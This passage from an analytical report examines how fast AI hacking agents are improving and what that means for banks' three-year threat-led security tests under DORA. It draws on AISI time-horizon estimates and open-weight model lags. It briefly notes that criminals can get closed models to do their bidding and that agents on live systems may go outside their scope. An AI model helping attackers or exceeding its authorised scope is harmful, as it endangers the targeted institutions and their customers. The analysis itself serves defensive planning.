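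An agent's failure has a small advantage over a human team's. The testing company can record which model, harness and budget failed, and if an evaluator later reports that a newer model solves a cyber range on which the old one always failed, the bank knows that its result is out of date. Nobody publishes comparable scores for human teams.

### How quickly the models are improving

AISI tracks progress by estimating a model's time horizon, the length of the longest hacking tasks it can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%. A task's length is the time human experts need for it. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

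In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* used the same figure for the areas of fastest progress. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, a figure it published in May. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had by then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

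Other researchers arrive at similar rates. METR's results on software engineering, a broader but related skill, imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. For hacking tasks, the safety research organisation Lyptus Research estimates a doubling every 5.7 months among models released since 2024 and every 9.8 months since 2019 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*).

As of 5 December 2026, AISI does not appear to have published a newer figure. Its tasks may now be too easy to produce one. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. But AISI said in December that it had repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing.

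#### Three years of doublings

At one doubling every 4.7 months, DORA's three-year cycle contains about 7.7 doublings, enough to multiply the starting figure by about 200. At the older rate, it contains 4.5 doublings, which multiply it by about 23.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks | 4.2 months | 8.6 | About 380-fold |
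| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 7.7 | About 200-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 6.3 | About 80-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 4.5 | About 23-fold |

If the best model at the time of a bank's test can reliably do tasks that take an expert one hour, the best model at the next test could do tasks that take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. At the older rate, it could do tasks that take about 23 hours, or three working days.

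Models also improve during a single test. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by half during the twelve weeks of the attack, and eight- or ninefold over the 62 to 65 weeks that a bank may take from notification to remediation plan. An agent chosen at the start of the process would be well behind the newest models by the time the bank received its final report.

These figures are very sensitive to the doubling time, which is uncertain. AISI fitted its curve to only a few models, and leaving out any one of them moves the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Across that range, three-year growth falls from about 440-fold to about 150-fold. Human experts had timed just over a third of the tasks, and AISI estimated the times for the rest. AISI describes the curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

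#### Task length is not the chance of a break-in

AISI measures time horizons on separate exercises, each testing a skill such as exploiting a website. It says these measurements do not show how models would fare against defended, real-world systems, so a 200-fold increase in task length does not mean a bank is 200 times more likely to suffer a break-in.

Suppose the easiest route into Bank A would take an expert 40 hours and the easiest route into Bank B would take two. An agent with a time horizon of ten hours would probably get into Bank B and fail at Bank A. After three doublings, which would take about 14 months at AISI's rate, an agent could have a time horizon of 80 hours and might get into both. Bank A might still be safe if its defenders shut out every intruder within an hour.

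The measured rate of progress also depends on the scale. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps on AISI's 32-step range "The Last Ones" as the best model eighteen months earlier. Task length would grow about 14-fold over the same period if it doubled every 4.7 months. The ESRB notes that models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of this range on average, and that the newest models of mid-2026 could complete all of it.

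Irregular measured large gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in finding and exploiting flaws, but almost none in evading detection, where the two models scored 51% and 52%. If that pattern continued, a bank's detection systems would go out of date more slowly than its outer defences. But this is one comparison between two models from the same developer, which is weak evidence for a three-year plan.

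### When the same ability arrives without safeguards

Developers of closed models can monitor their customers, ban them and withdraw a model. Developers lose these options once a model's weights are public. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough guide to when criminals could run models with today's strongest abilities on their own machines.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed much like Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and on simulated networks, like Claude Opus 4.5, which was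 seven months older. Safeguards on the open-weight models did little to hinder AISI.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models continued to lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. A bank that had a threat-led test in December 2026 would then be about two and a half years from its next one.

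The lag may not stay the same. AISI warns that its result cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An early test came on 23 July, when AISI and its US counterpart published results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it only in April.

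On a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most severe outcome. The best closed models did so on an average of twenty tasks. An open-weight model can be three months behind on one measure and much further behind on another. Even on "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 was well short of the best closed models, which completed it six or seven times in ten.

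Criminals do not have to wait for an open-weight model if they can get a closed one to do what they ask, as the attacker in Mexico did. They may therefore gain a given ability sooner than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests. AISI treats that lag as the time that defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare.

### Which results keep their value

A threat-led test produces some findings about the bank itself, which stay true until the bank changes. It also shows how the bank fared against one attacker, and that result can go out of date with the next model release.

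| Output of the test | How well it keeps | What would end its value |
|---|---|---|
| A repaired fault | Well | A later change that brings the fault back, or a way around the repair |
| Separation between networks | Well | A new connection, or a flaw in the equipment that separates them |
| Time needed to restore a service | Fairly well | New systems, or an attacker who also reaches the backups |
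| Time needed to notice and shut out an intruder | The time keeps, but it may stop being fast enough | Faster or stealthier attackers |
| "Testers found no way in" | Badly | The next stronger model |

**Repaired faults** are the most lasting result of a test, because even a much stronger attacker cannot use a hole that no longer exists. Repairs may matter more as models improve. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, attributed the danger to flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a huge scale, rather than to new kinds of attack invented by AI. Officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

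Zero Energy, a month later, was less comforting because the two Astra models got through it without relying on long-neglected faults. Repairs close the routes that testers found, but a strong model may find one that nobody had looked for.

**Separation between networks** did not keep the models out of the research zone on Zero Energy. It usually consists of rules on a piece of equipment, which can have flaws of its own. A payment system with no connection to the office network is safer, but few banks could run one that way. Separation still slows attackers down and gives defenders more places to notice them.

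Recovery times depend mainly on backups, staff and practice. A bank that needs nine hours to rebuild its payment system will need about nine hours whether the intruder was a student or the best model of 2029. That estimate no longer holds if a stronger attacker also destroys the backups or strikes the bank's cloud provider on the same day.

**Response times** measured in a test stay accurate, but they can stop showing whether defenders are fast enough. Defenders who took twenty hours to shut out an intruder on Zero Energy would have stopped a typical run of GPT-6 Astra, but the same response would have come almost five hours too late against a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra.

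When a test finds no way in, that result depends on the attacker's skill, budget and luck, among other things. It can still be useful, because a bank that withstands a strong agent has at least shown that it lacks the faults such an agent usually finds, which many firms in the CBEST reviews could not have shown. But this result is the part of the test that goes out of date soonest, so it is a poor basis for a supervisor's judgement about the next three years.

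### How a leg-up stands in for a stronger attacker

Threat-led tests already allow for attackers more capable than today's. When a bank gives stalled testers a leg-up, it in effect assumes that a better attacker would have got past that point without help.

The invented bank's testers spent five weeks trying to get in from outside, then received a standard laptop as a leg-up. The five weeks are evidence about the attackers of that year, and a stronger model might need only an afternoon. The results from after the leg-up stay useful longer, because they show what any intruder would find inside the bank. If the test had ended in the fifth week, the bank would have had only the results that go out of date soonest.

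AISI is building the same idea into its range. According to Thesis9, the next version of Zero Energy will test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold in it, so that evaluators can tell skill at breaking in from skill at moving around inside.

A leg-up simulates a stronger attacker only at the stage where the bank gives it. Once inside, the testers still work at their own speed and with their own skill. At the invented bank, they took nine days to reach the payment system, and a later model that entered in an afternoon would probably cross the network faster too. Leg-ups are also limited because the control team should not switch off a security control, even if a future attacker may be able to defeat it.

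When the control team chooses a leg-up, it is also guessing what attackers will be able to do. If it gives the testers an ordinary employee's account, the test doesn't show what an attacker who starts with an administrator's account could do. The log of leg-ups in the final report at least lets later readers see which abilities the test assumed and which the testers actually had.

### Testing more often, and its costs

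Crisanto and colleagues found that financial authorities increasingly consider periodic vulnerability assessments and scheduled updates insufficient, and want firms to do this work more continuously and with help from AI. Their finding concerns routine security work rather than threat-led tests, but EU supervisors could shorten the cycle of threat-led tests without a new law, because DORA lets them ask a firm to test more often than every three years.

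Another answer is to test again when the models change. No authority appears to require this for threat-led tests, though some come close to requiring it. Crisanto and colleagues describe guidance from New York's financial regulator on extra precautions for periods of heightened threat, which can result from the release of a frontier model that materially changes cyber risk. Australia's securities regulator has asked firms to test whether their key controls still work as threats change.

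Institutions can't run a full threat-led test after every important model release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first partners 50 days after it introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the attack phase of a DORA test lasts at least 84 days. Testers would still be using one model when its successor arrived.

The main expense of running more tests would be people's time, since computing costs little by comparison. Each test occupies the control team, the testers, the blue team and the authority's test manager, and then the staff who fix the problems it finds. The ESRB notes that cyber defence burdens smaller institutions disproportionately, partly because some costs, such as staffing and dealing with regulators, do not shrink with the size of the firm.

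Organisations are already falling behind on repairs. Crisanto and colleagues cite a finding by the US telecoms company Verizon that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's critical list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. A bank that starts a new test before finishing the repairs from the last one will pay to find the same flaws again.

Fatigue is harder to measure, and no public data from threat-led tests appear to show how large a problem it is, but the worry is reasonable. The blue team is useful in a test because it believes the attack may be real. If banks ran secret tests every few months, the person on duty at night might start to treat each strange alarm as another exercise, even during a real attack.

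Routine agent attacks between the formal tests, like those XBOW sells, would cost less and could use each new model soon after its release. A finding of "no way in" would then be more up to date than with any three-year cycle. However, the defenders would probably know about these attacks, so the results would reveal little about how they respond to a surprise attack. Each extra run on live systems would also give the agent another chance to go outside its scope.

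The simplest response to uncertainty about future models is to assume that one of them will break in. Crisanto and colleagues see authorities moving this way, focusing more on containing intruders and restoring services as successful breaches become more likely. A bank can practise both without the newest model, but this practice does not show whether its outer defences have become easier to break. A bank that relied on it alone might let those defences weaken without noticing.
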